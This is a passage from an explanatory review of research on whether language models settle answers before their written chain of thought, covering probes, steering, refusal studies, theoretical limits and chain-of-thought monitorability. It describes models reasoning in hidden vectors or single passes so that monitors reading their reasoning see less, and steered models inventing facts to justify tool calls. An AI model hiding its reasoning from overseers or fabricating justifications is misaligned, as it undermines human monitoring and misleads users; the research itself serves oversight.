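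Another model, GPT-5-mini, then classified the reasoning behind the steered wrong answers by whether its premises were true and whether the conclusion followed from them. Cox and colleagues call it confabulation when the reasoning includes a false premise that supports the wrong answer. For example, one model steered towards "plausible" on a sports question wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. One model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then called it implausible that limes were the cheapest.

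The reasoning often had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them, which the researchers call hallucination. To check the judge's consistency, they had it label a random sample of 200 responses again. It had first labelled 108 of them hallucination, 47 confabulation, 40 non-entailment and 5 sound. The second time, it gave the same label to 81.5% of them.

### What the steering test leaves open

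Cox and colleagues consider whether steering simply breaks the model's ability to reason. They reply that if it did, random vectors should work equally well. They also argue that confabulation requires intact reasoning, because the model has to find a false premise that fits the conclusion. This is a good reply for the confabulated chains, but those were less than a quarter of the sample. More than half of the sample was incoherent in just the way we would expect if steering had damaged the model's reasoning.

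Steering might also change the answer indirectly, by changing the written reasoning. The researchers argue against this by pointing to non-entailment, where the premises stay correct but the answer still flips, so the written reasoning can't have caused the flip. However, they add the vector at every token after the prompt, including the answer itself, so it may push the model towards "yes" or "no" as it answers. They acknowledge this and say that non-entailment is compatible with both explanations.

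The steering formula applies only after the colon, so it doesn't alter the pre-reasoning state. Steering therefore shows that a direction found in that state affects the answer when added later, but not that the early state fixed the answer. Cox and colleagues suggest stopping the steering before the final answer. Changing the state only at the colon would test the early state more directly.

The misleading chains are harder to reconcile with an early decision. GPT-5 made small edits to each model's own reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. On Anachronisms, this changed more than half of every model's answers, although the probe had predicted the original answers almost perfectly. Cox and colleagues describe the early answer as "held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can override it, so it is better described as a leaning than as a decision.

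The probe could also succeed because the pre-reasoning state predicts what the model will write. When a model reads about an iPhone at Iwo Jima, its hidden states probably encode that something doesn't fit. The model then writes that iPhones did not exist in 1945, and concludes from that sentence that there is an anachronism. In this case the probe would predict the answer almost perfectly even if the answer depended entirely on the written reasoning. Cox and colleagues think the probe picks up general concepts such as implausibility, from which an observer can infer the answer, and they doubt that it finds a feature meaning "my answer is A".

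The researchers repeated the experiments on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe scored above 0.9 on Anachronisms, but on the remaining tasks it scored considerably lower than it had in the other models. Steering changed only slightly more answers than the orthogonal vectors did, even on Anachronisms. The researchers suggest that reasoning models rely more on what they write, because reinforcement learning rewards chains of thought that lead to good answers. The steering method may also be unsuitable for this model, which uses a mixture-of-experts design that sends each token through only some of its parameters.

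### Deciding whether to call a tool

Because of that design, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, left GPT-OSS 20B out of their steering tests. They studied two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each prompt contained a user's request and a list of tools, such as a weather lookup function, and the model had to decide whether to call one. The prompts came from NVIDIA's When2Call benchmark and the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL).

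A linear probe on the model's internal state just before the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would call a tool. Its AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The AUROC fell when the model was about 5% of the way through its reasoning, then returned to nearly 1 by the end. The probe reads only one position, while the model can still use earlier states through attention, so this dip need not mean that the model had become undecided.

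The early probe and a probe at the end of the reasoning agreed more than 80% of the time. In up to a fifth of cases, then, the decision looked different after the reasoning, although some of the disagreement may be probe error. The prompts make many decisions easy to predict. Some When2Call prompts offer no tools, and half of the BFCL set was built from requests that none of the tools fit. Comparing the early probe with a classifier trained on only the prompt text would show how much the hidden states add.

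Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the model using the difference between its average state before tool calls and its average state before other responses. They added this difference both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote, so their test, unlike Cox's, alters the pre-reasoning state as well as all later states. The table shows how many of 100 decisions changed at the highest steering strength.

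| Model | When2Call, calls suppressed | When2Call, calls induced | BFCL, calls suppressed | BFCL, calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 49% | 62% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | 18% | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, with reasoning | 11% | 21% | 58% | 79% |

Esakkiraja and colleagues report that steering changed 7 to 79% of decisions, depending on model and benchmark, although one of their weakest settings changed only 3%. As a control, they steered with a direction for true and false statements taken from an unrelated task, and no decisions changed. This is a more demanding control than a random vector because the direction represents a distinction in the model.

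In Qwen3-4B, steering changed more decisions with reasoning than without it in all four comparisons, and about twice as many or more in three of them. This counts against the idea that the model has fully decided before it starts reasoning. If it had, steering should work about equally well in both modes. Some of the vector's effect probably comes through the reasoning text or builds up over the many extra tokens.

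The reasoning often justified the new decision. One user asked a model to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, it noted the same problem but concluded that setting the volume was the right action, and set it to 100. Two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the steered responses into six categories. On When2Call, they chose the same category for 58 of the tool calls that steering had induced in Qwen3-4B. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had made up facts, values or user intentions, and in the other 5 it had noted an obstacle and dismissed it.

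This pattern partly results from the set-up. In these cases the model had originally declined to call a tool, often because no tool fitted or the user had left out necessary information. Justifying a call anyway would require inventing something. When steering suppressed a call, the models more often hesitated at length or went back and forth. In one case, a model wrote nearly three times as many words about whether the city name "Pleasanton" also needed a state, then asked the user for more details.

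### Refusing a request

Developers hope that reasoning will help models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) argue that current reasoning models make little use of it for this. They gave four reasoning models, with up to about 20 billion parameters, thousands of harmful requests and thousands of harmless requests that sound harmful. Four classifier models voted on whether each final response was a refusal.

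A linear probe on the hidden state at the first reasoning token predicted the vote with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. The researchers also probed positions in the prompt and found a signal that was weak through most of it and rose sharply near the end. A classifier trained on only the first generated word did little better than chance, so the word itself doesn't explain the probe's accuracy. But reasoning models tend to begin with much the same words whatever the request, so a classifier that reads the whole request would again be a better comparison.

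Ri and colleagues ran each request 32 times with reasoning and 32 times without, then compared the majority outcomes. Depending on the model and the type of request, 70–97% of outcomes stayed the same. With reasoning, three models complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B refused both more often. No model became better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

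They also cut chains off at different points and sampled eight final responses from each. If q is the share of refusals among the eight, their measure is the average of

4q(1 − q)

which is 0 when all eight responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. Coin tosses would give 0.875 on average. With only the first 20% of the reasoning, every model was already below 0.2. Ri and colleagues conclude that later reasoning rarely changes the outcome.

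This conclusion depends on how the responses were sampled. The researchers appear to have forced the model to answer as soon as its reasoning was cut off. Eight forced answers could all be refusals at 20% of the reasoning and all be compliant at 60%, and the measure would be 0 at both points even though the answer had changed. To support the conclusion, the researchers would have to let the model continue reasoning from the cut, or compare whether it refuses or complies at different cuts.

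Ri and colleagues made that comparison sentence by sentence. Three other models labelled each sentence of the reasoning as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of chains switched sides at least once. The researchers sampled 100 final responses from just before each switch and 100 from just after it. In 71–92% of switches, the share of refusals did not change significantly, and about three quarters of switches came when at least 95% of the responses already agreed. Some switches had little room to change the share, though. If 98% of responses are refusals and the text turns from compliance back to refusal, the share can rise by only 2 percentage points. That switch would appear to have no effect even if the sentence helped to keep the refusal in place.

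Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found instead that a model's chain of thought influences whether it refuses a request. They had four reasoning models each generate five chains of thought for each of 1,946 requests, then sampled five final responses from each chain. An automatic evaluator scored every response from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If a model had decided before reasoning, its responses to the same request should vary as much within one chain as across several. In all four models, they varied less within a chain. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003, so the chain almost completely determined the outcome.

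Part of that reduction comes from sample size. Suppose a model complies 10% of the time, whatever it has written. The standard deviation of 25 scores would average about 0.28, and that of 5 scores about 0.17, so the variation would appear to shrink even though the chain had no influence. But on some requests, some chains always led to refusal and others always to compliance. Sample size can't explain that difference, so on those requests the reasoning clearly determined whether the model complied.

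Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 such requests per model and resampled the rest of the chain after each sentence. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. One request asked how to commit identity theft and use stolen credit cards. The model refused in all 15 continuations when the chain began with "someone is asking me" how to do this, but its average compliance score was 0.98 when the chain began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" do it. These openings had broadly similar effects on a second model that had imitated the same teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually. That model was trained to reason about safety rules, but it is also larger than the others, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

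The two sets of findings are compatible. Most requests have a predictable outcome, which is enough to produce a high AUROC, but Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately selected requests that could go either way. If the first sentence of the reasoning settles the outcome, the outcome will also look settled 20% of the way through the reasoning. A safety experiment by Ri and colleagues supports this account. Starting the reasoning with "Let's think about safety first" reduced Olmo-3-7B-Think's compliance with harmful requests from 70.6% to 30.7% and raised its refusals of harmless requests from 21.2% to 49.1%. Those five words changed the outcomes, so the prompt had not already fixed them.

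### Forecasts

Forecasting offers some of the best evidence that reasoning can leave an answer mostly unchanged. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to predict real events from news articles in the prompt. They made the 32-billion-parameter version answer immediately by giving it an empty reasoning section. On 67% of test questions, this answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning.

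That figure may be close to the highest possible. In the 8-billion-parameter version, a single run with reasoning matched the model's most common answer at most 66% of the time. If the larger model varies as much, its forced answer predicts its usual answer about as well as a full run of reasoning does. Its stated confidence without reasoning also closely tracked its stated confidence with reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90).

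Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the answer forced before reasoning was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and led to the same wrong answer in 72%. Sarfati and colleagues sorted the questions by the entropy of the forced answer. Reasoning raised accuracy from 54% to 56% in the lowest third, from 35% to 39% in the middle third, and from 9% to 13% in the highest. They trained a classifier to skip the reasoning when the forced answer looked settled, which cut the number of generated tokens by 30–47% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

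These results probably don't carry over to tasks such as mathematics. A forecast depends heavily on whether the model has the right facts, and reasoning can't supply missing ones. The 8B model was right on 86–94% of questions when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and on 26–33% when they didn't.

The articles can also affect a forecast without a detectable change in the reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time from the 8B model's prompts. In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than 0.05, and in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs of the same prompt. Each probability was an average over only three runs, so some of the shifts may be chance. When they inserted a false article instead, the model usually treated it as true and cited it openly. It used the article without mentioning it on only 2.5% of questions.

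The study's main result concerns calibration, which is whether forecasts made with 70% confidence come true 70% of the time. To measure it, the researchers group forecasts by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

where nᵢ is the number of forecasts in group i and N is the total. If half of the forecasts claim 90% confidence and are right 70% of the time, and the other half claim 50% and are right 50% of the time, the error is 0.10. The 8B model's stated confidence had an error of 0.093. It was too high above 50%: forecasts made with 93% confidence were right only 70% of the time. A probe trained to predict whether the forecast would be correct had an error of 0.044. In two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, probes reduced the error from 0.287 to 0.054 and from 0.255 to 0.102.

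This is not evidence of an early decision, because the calibrated probe reads the 8B model late in its reasoning, while the forced answers come from the 32B model. It also doesn't show that the 8B model's internal state contained more information about whether its forecasts were correct than its stated confidence did. The probe and the stated confidence were equally good at ranking correct forecasts above incorrect ones, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, so the stated figures were about as informative, but inflated. The probe was calibrated using thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, and the same data could have been used to rescale the stated confidence. Sarfati and colleagues tried such rescaling in a separate test on mathematics problems. For a model trained to report its confidence accurately, the rescaled figures had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe, 0.125 compared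 with 0.143, although the probe was better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

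## How much can a model work out without writing it down?

Models can often answer simple yes/no questions before writing any reasoning, but they do little better than guessing when they have to count a long string of digits without writing anything. This is partly because a model's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can carry out in a row before it produces a token.

### Layers and steps

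Each layer works on the output of the layers below it, so a step that needs the result of another step has to happen in a later layer. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers, so it produces each token in 36 sequential stages. A longer prompt gives the model more positions to process in parallel, but no extra layers.

Written reasoning lifts this limit. Each token the model writes becomes input to the first layer at the next position, so all 36 layers can use the result it records. Attention alone can't do this, because a layer can read only what lower layers computed at earlier positions. Layer 10 can't use a result that first appears in layer 30, even at later positions, unless the model writes it down.

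In the earlier example, the model must say whether a string of 60 zeros and ones has an even number of ones (its parity). A running tally takes 60 steps in a row, more than 36 layers allow, but there are quicker methods. The model could combine the digits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, reducing 60 values to 30, 15, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1 in six rounds. Or it could use attention to average all the digits at once. An average of 31/60 means 31 ones, and a later layer then only has to recognise 31 as odd. The model must store the average precisely enough to tell 31/60 from 30/60, which takes about 6 bits, or about 20 bits for a string of a million digits.

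### What the theorems assume

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves limits for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and stores its numbers in a fixed number of bits, while the input length n can grow without bound, a single pass can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰. These are problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of n. Parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, is not in AC⁰, so every such model must fail once the string is long enough.

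The limit is looser if the number of bits grows with log n. A single pass can then solve only problems in TC⁰, which also allows gates that check whether more than half of their inputs are 1. TC⁰ includes parity. Li and colleagues prove this limit for fixed-point numbers but leave open whether it holds for floating-point numbers, which real models normally use.

Writing only a few tokens doesn't help. A model that writes six binary tokens before answering a question about 64 digits can produce only 64 different texts, so a circuit could try all of them in parallel and keep the one the model would have written. The same argument works whenever the number of written tokens grows no faster than log n, where n is the input length.

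However, a model of fixed depth and fixed precision that writes T tokens can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can, as long as the length of its vectors grows with log n. In the proof, each token is the output of one gate. Information attached to each position specifies which gate comes next and where its inputs are. Attention fetches those inputs, the small network computes the gate, and the model writes the result for later steps to use. Combining two digits for parity takes four AND, OR and NOT gates, so 60 digits need 59 × 4 = 236 tokens. This may also explain why dots didn't help the models that Wei and colleagues tested, since a row of dots records no intermediate results.

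Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, relate the length of the reasoning to computing time. They let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the total length, prompt and reasoning together, and prove that

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME*(t² + n²)

Here CoT(t) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t written tokens, TIME(t) is the set that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and the asterisk means that logarithmic factors are ignored. With about n tokens, a transformer can therefore do any task that needs only one pass over the input and a fixed amount of memory, such as parity. If the number of tokens can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

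The left half of that result needs three assumptions about the architecture. Each attention head must spread its attention equally over the positions it selects and ignore all others. Each position may attend only to earlier positions, not to itself. Each part of a layer must be able to select a portion of its input and normalise only that portion, whereas standard models normalise the whole vector. The right half holds without these assumptions. The claim that about n written tokens add anything at this precision also depends on the conjecture, widely believed among complexity theorists, that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹.

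Both papers prove that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them. The theorem about T gates allows different parameters for each input length. The limits on unwritten computation concern inputs that grow without bound, so they don't rule out a 36-layer model finding the parity of 60 digits in a single pass. When a real model fails at this, the cause is more likely to be what it learned in training.

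Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on a harder task, working out where five objects end up after a series of rearrangements. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate for guessing among five positions. Models that wrote out the arrangement after each step did well, but they had also received more information in training. To control for this, the researchers trained a third group to predict the same intermediate arrangements without writing them down for later use. That group still failed, which suggests that the written steps helped by allowing more computation.

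### How far ahead do models look?

To find out what real models work out in advance, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, trained an adapter called Tele-Lens to read hidden states along the chain. (This is Liyan Xu's group at Tencent, not the Xu and colleagues who measured answer entropy.) Tele-Lens builds on the logit lens, the method that Ali and colleagues used to measure entropy inside the layers, but transforms the hidden state first:

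h′ = GeLU((h + e)A)B
P = softmax(h′L)

The matrix A compresses the hidden state h to 256 numbers, GeLU is a smooth function that suppresses negative values, and B expands the result back to the size of h. L is the model's own output matrix, which stays fixed during training. The vector e specifies how many tokens ahead the adapter should predict, and the researchers left it out when the target was the final answer. They trained a separate adapter for each layer and each kind of target.

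The researchers tested two models on 12 tasks. Three tasks have explicit steps, such as computing parity or finding whether two points lie on the same loop. Five involve mathematics or logic, and four mainly test knowledge or reading. The models were Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that the researchers trained with reinforcement learning on these tasks so that its reasoning would be short and regular. They expected any planning ahead to be clearest in this second model.

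On parity, neither model's states revealed the answer until the count was complete. In the 7B model, the adapter assigned the final answer an average probability of 0.51 after the second-to-last digit and 0.97 after the last. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 0.51 and 0.94.

A probability near 0.5 is expected while many digits remain, but it is more surprising with one digit left, because the model already has the count so far and the last digit is in the prompt. The model could work out the answer in a single pass at that point, but it apparently doesn't until it reaches the last digit in its written reasoning. However, the adapter may have missed a signal that appears only just before the end, because the same adapter has to work at every position in the chain.

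On commonsense questions, by contrast, hidden states near the start of the chain already carried a rough signal about the answer, as in the yes/no tasks that Cox and colleagues studied. But on almost all tasks, answers read from these early states were less accurate than those Qwen3-32B gave when it had to reply without reasoning, and answers given after reasoning were usually more accurate than both. Liyan Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a vague impression, not the product of a plan.

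The comparison is somewhat biased against the early states. The adapter reads one state in one layer, while a direct answer can draw on every prompt position and all the remaining layers. An imperfect adapter would score lower even if the model had already computed its answer. The gap therefore shows that the answer is harder to read from the early states, but it doesn't measure how much of the answer the model has worked out.

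The early signal was still useful for deciding when to skip reasoning. The researchers computed the entropy over 20 possible answer tokens within the first five tokens of reasoning and divided it by its maximum, log 20. When the result fell below 0.1, they made Qwen3-32B answer at once. This skipped the reasoning on 16.2% of commonsense questions and none of the parity questions. Across all 12 tasks, it skipped only 2.8%, and accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points.

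Tele-Lens also had limited success in predicting the course of the reasoning. In the 7B model, the adapter's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy generally fell for tokens further ahead. States at the start of the chain predicted its total length well only on parity and one other task. In both, longer inputs need longer reasoning, so the adapter could have relied on input length. The predictions were poor on the task with loops, where the length of the reasoning depends on the distance between two points.

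### Two answers about simple sums

Arithmetic with two or three steps is a more promising place to look for calculation that a model doesn't write down, because the model could do some of the sums while it reads the question. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues concluded in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (2024) that models do this, but they reversed that conclusion in a later version of the paper, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026).

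A typical problem is "A=1+B, B=2+3, A=?". Given three solved examples, the model copies out both equations, writes "B=5", substitutes it into the equation for A and ends with "A=6". Finding B takes one step and finding A takes two. The researchers trained a linear probe for every token position and layer to read each variable's value, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. The table gives the highest accuracy any probe reached before the reasoning began.

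| Model | B, one step: 2024 version → published (%) | A, two steps: 2024 version → published (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7 → 50.5 | 54.7 → 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 → 50.5 | 72.5 → 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 → 67.4 | 69.7 → 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 100 → 56.1 | 63.4 → 18.6 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 96.5 → 36.9 | 50.0 → 17.8 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 100 → 37.4 | 57.7 → 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.2 → 29.6 | 63.4 → 26.0 |
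| Llama-3.2-3B | 86.5 → 33.2 | 47.9 → 17.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 91.4 → 28.9 | 39.6 → 17.8 |

The models and the problems are the same, so the difference almost certainly comes from how the researchers divided the problems between training and testing. In the 2024 version, no two problems were identical, but a sum such as 2+3 could occur in both the training and test sets. All values are single digits, so there are only 110 possible sums and differences of two digits, and each would occur about 90 times in the training set. A probe could learn to match the hidden state after "2+3" with 5, even if the model had not added the numbers. In the published version, no expression in the test set occurs in the training set.

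Even on the stricter test, the models may have worked out something about B. For A, five of the nine models have the same accuracy, 17.8%, which suggests that their probes simply guessed the most common digit. For B, every model scores above 17.8%, and Qwen2.5-32B reaches 67.4%. The stricter test may also underestimate what the models have computed, because a probe can fit the training set by memorising individual expressions and then fail on new ones even if the hidden state contains the sum. Still, the same kind of probe reached at least 95% for B in every model once the reasoning was under way, so it can read values from unfamiliar expressions when the signal is strong.

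The change also reversed a finding about irrelevant sums. Some problems included a variable C that the model didn't need. In the 2024 version, probes read C from Qwen2.5-7B with 99.1% accuracy before the reasoning, and Kudo and colleagues concluded that the model computes everything and later ignores what it doesn't need. In the published version, the accuracy was 43.7%, and they suggested that the model avoids unnecessary sums. But the accuracy before the reasoning was only slightly higher, at 47.7%, for B, a variable the model did need in the same problems.

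Both versions also used activation patching, which copies hidden states from a run on one problem into a run on another. In the 2024 version, the researchers replaced the states at the end of "B=2+3" in the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B's answer always changed to that of the other problem when the model then wrote its own reasoning, but never changed when it was made to keep the original reasoning. The changed answers don't show that the model had already computed B, because the replaced states included the one at the equation's last digit, so the patch may just have given the model a different sum to do.

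In the published version, Kudo and colleagues kept the written steps fixed and replaced the model's internal states for one equation at a time, in blocks of four layers. Replacing the states for "B=2+3" in the prompt had almost no effect on whether the model wrote "B=5", but replacing those for the same equation in the reasoning did have an effect. The final answer also depended mostly on the last steps. They conclude that the reasoning is faithful on these problems. However, the prompt's examples dictated which steps to write, and each written step contained all the information the next one needed. A model that reasons freely may leave out steps and do them internally.

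### Turning hidden states into words

A probe can detect only what researchers trained it to find, which is a problem if nobody knows what an unwritten step might contain. The logit lens is more open-ended because it can return any token in the vocabulary, and it requires no training. If a model is working out 3 + 5 as a step in a larger calculation, "8" may appear among the most probable tokens several layers before the end. But the result is only a list of single tokens, and it is often unintelligible when a middle layer represents information differently from the last one.

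An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to describe another model's hidden state in sentences. In one design, the natural-language autoencoder, the verbaliser receives a single hidden state, without the prompt or the answer, and writes a description of it. A second model, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the state from that description alone, and training rewards descriptions that make this possible. Both models start as copies of the model under study.

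In 2026, researchers tested publicly available verbalisers of this kind on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models had to answer about 900 competition mathematics problems without written reasoning. The researchers verbalised the hidden state at the last position before the answer, from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Gemma answered 15% of the problems correctly and Llama 18%.

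Some descriptions seemed to show Gemma working through the problem. When Gemma had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), the description mentioned the slope formula, the value 14/7 and the answer, 2. In another problem, Gemma had to find the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 both have factors other than themselves and 1. The correct answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a special kind of composite number, of which 561 is the smallest.

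Most descriptions were far less coherent. They often mentioned the model's answer, but usually among several other numbers. Of the 763 descriptions that preceded a wrong answer from Gemma, only about 3% gave even an ambiguous hint of the mistake.

A plausible description may also be invented. A verbaliser that can guess the problem and the answer from the hidden state could make up a calculation that connects them. The reconstructions were not accurate enough to argue that the reconstructor must have needed real details of the computation from the description. Qwen's reconstructions were on average further from the true states than a single well-chosen vector would have been, and they barely changed when the researchers altered a key number in the problem.

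The researchers also tried to correct mistakes by editing the descriptions. They changed the reference to Carmichael numbers so that it described the actual problem, then steered Gemma with the difference between the reconstructions of the edited and original descriptions. Gemma then answered correctly. Across 65 candidate problems, this steering corrected 11 answers, but vectors taken at random from other problems corrected 10. Almost any disturbance seems to have been enough to change some answers, so the successful edits don't show that the descriptions had identified the mistakes.

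The researchers also tested a verbaliser that answers questions about Qwen3-8B's hidden states. When asked to show each step of the computation, it wrote clearer descriptions, but some were fluent solutions to a different problem. When it could read the hidden states at the words of the problem, it wrote out a solution even where Qwen3-8B had got the problem completely wrong, so in those cases the verbaliser was evidently solving the problem itself.

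### Reasoning in vectors

Developers can also lift the limit on serial steps without making a model write words. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes *latent* chain of thought, which replaces written steps with vectors. The model feeds a vector back in as its next input instead of choosing a token. Each vector gives the model another pass through its layers, as a written token does, but leaves no text to read.

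A method called CODI trains a model to reason with a few vectors instead of words. The model learns to solve the same problems both with written reasoning and with vectors, and training pushes its hidden states just before the answer to be similar in both cases. Researchers applied CODI to Llama 3.2 1B, using six steps of vector reasoning, and added a third mode in which the same model answered directly. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the model scored 67.8% with direct answers, 80.4% with written reasoning and 83.3% with vectors. Neither kind of reasoning helped on commonsense questions.

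To find out what the vectors contained, the researchers used problems with two intermediate results. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and then each member recruits 2 more people. The calculation is 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed 8 at the third vector and 16 at the fifth. The same positions held the intermediate results in other problems, usually even when the model's final answer was wrong.

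Replacing these vectors confirmed that the model used them. Accuracy stayed the same when the replacements came from problems with the same intermediate result, and fell when the result was different. When the researchers replaced the fifth vector, the model gave the final answer implied by the new intermediate result much more often than it did with a random vector, though not in most cases. The original numbers were still in the prompt, so the model could calculate partly from those.

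In another test, researchers obscured the numbers in the prompt by averaging the hidden states over many versions of each problem. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the six vectors brought accuracy back to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Vectors averaged over other problems with the same two intermediate results worked just as well, so those results seem to have been most of the useful information in the vectors.

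This result is much clearer than those from the verbalisers, but the conditions were favourable. The problems came from 20 templates with a known sequence of steps, so the researchers knew which numbers to look for. The model had also learned to write the same calculations in words, which probably encouraged it to store word-like results in its vectors. A larger model trained only for correct answers might use a code that the logit lens can't decode.

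### Newer models write down less

The amount a model can do without writing has grown as models have improved. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, found that models reason better without a written chain when their base model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

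where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the ith of N tokens. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A plausible reason for the link is that people leave out steps when they write. To predict the result that follows a skipped calculation, a model has to do the calculation within a single pass.

Wang and colleagues also found that some changes to the architecture improve unwritten reasoning. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times, which allows more serial steps per token without adding layers. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly works this way. Outside researchers have few such models to study. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) relies on a single open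 family, Ouro, because no other combined strong reasoning with an adjustable number of loops.

The OpenAI study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make models better at controlling what they put in their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues describe this control and the ability to reason without writing as imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model through its reasoning, but they expect such monitoring to become harder as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

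According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the earlier models tested, the limit was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty and don't translate directly into a number of hidden steps, because a student may spend much of the 40 minutes on approaches that fail, while a model may recognise the right one at once.

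By comparison, Gemma 3 27B solved only 45 of the 123 easiest problems in the verbaliser test. A typical contestant in a national mathematics competition could probably solve each of the 123 within a minute. Kudo's and Liyan Xu's groups studied models of similar size or smaller, so their findings that models compute a sum only as they write it, and a parity only at the last digit, may not hold for the strongest current models.

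## At what point in a long chain of reasoning does the answer settle?

When a model counts the ones in a string, its answer can't settle until it reaches the last digit. On most questions the answer can settle earlier, and a reasoning model may write for pages after its answer has stopped changing. Two studies from 2026 tracked answers through long chains of thought and found that they often settle well before the reasoning ends. Their results differ on whether the timing depends more on the question or on the model, and other researchers have found answers that settle only near the end.

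### Comparing the hidden states with the text

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its reasoning. The study used DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B on two tests with four options per question. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which usually take several steps of reasoning.

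One method was an attention probe, which reads the hidden states of one layer at every position up to the cut. In its simplest form, such a probe computes

αⱼ = exp(u·hⱼ) / Σ exp(u·hₖ)
prediction = softmax(V Σ αⱼhⱼ)

where hⱼ is the hidden state at position j, and u and V are learned weights. The vector u determines which positions count most, and V turns their weighted average into probabilities for A, B, C and D. Boppana and colleagues trained one probe per layer on MMLU chains cut at random points, with the model's own eventual answer as the label. They also forced answers at the same points and compared the probabilities of the four letters. Finally, they gave the unfinished text to a monitor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. It named the option that the model seemed to be heading for, or replied "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

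An ordinary linear probe, which reads a single position, predicted the final answer only 31.9% of the time on average across all positions in R1's MMLU chains, compared with 88.0% for the attention probe and about 28% for chance. R1's answer apparently isn't present at every token, so a probe has to find the positions that contain it. The linear probes that stayed near chance in earlier studies of Gemma-3 and Qwen1.5 may have failed for the same reason. Linear probes have done much better when they always read the same position, such as the end of the prompt.

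A more powerful probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the hidden states. Boppana and colleagues tried to rule this out by training an attention probe on random labels, which scored 28.2%. This control doesn't settle the matter, because random labels have no connection with new questions, so a probe trained on them would score at chance however much it could compute. The forced answers are better evidence because they involve no trained probe and gave broadly similar results.

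### When the text lags behind

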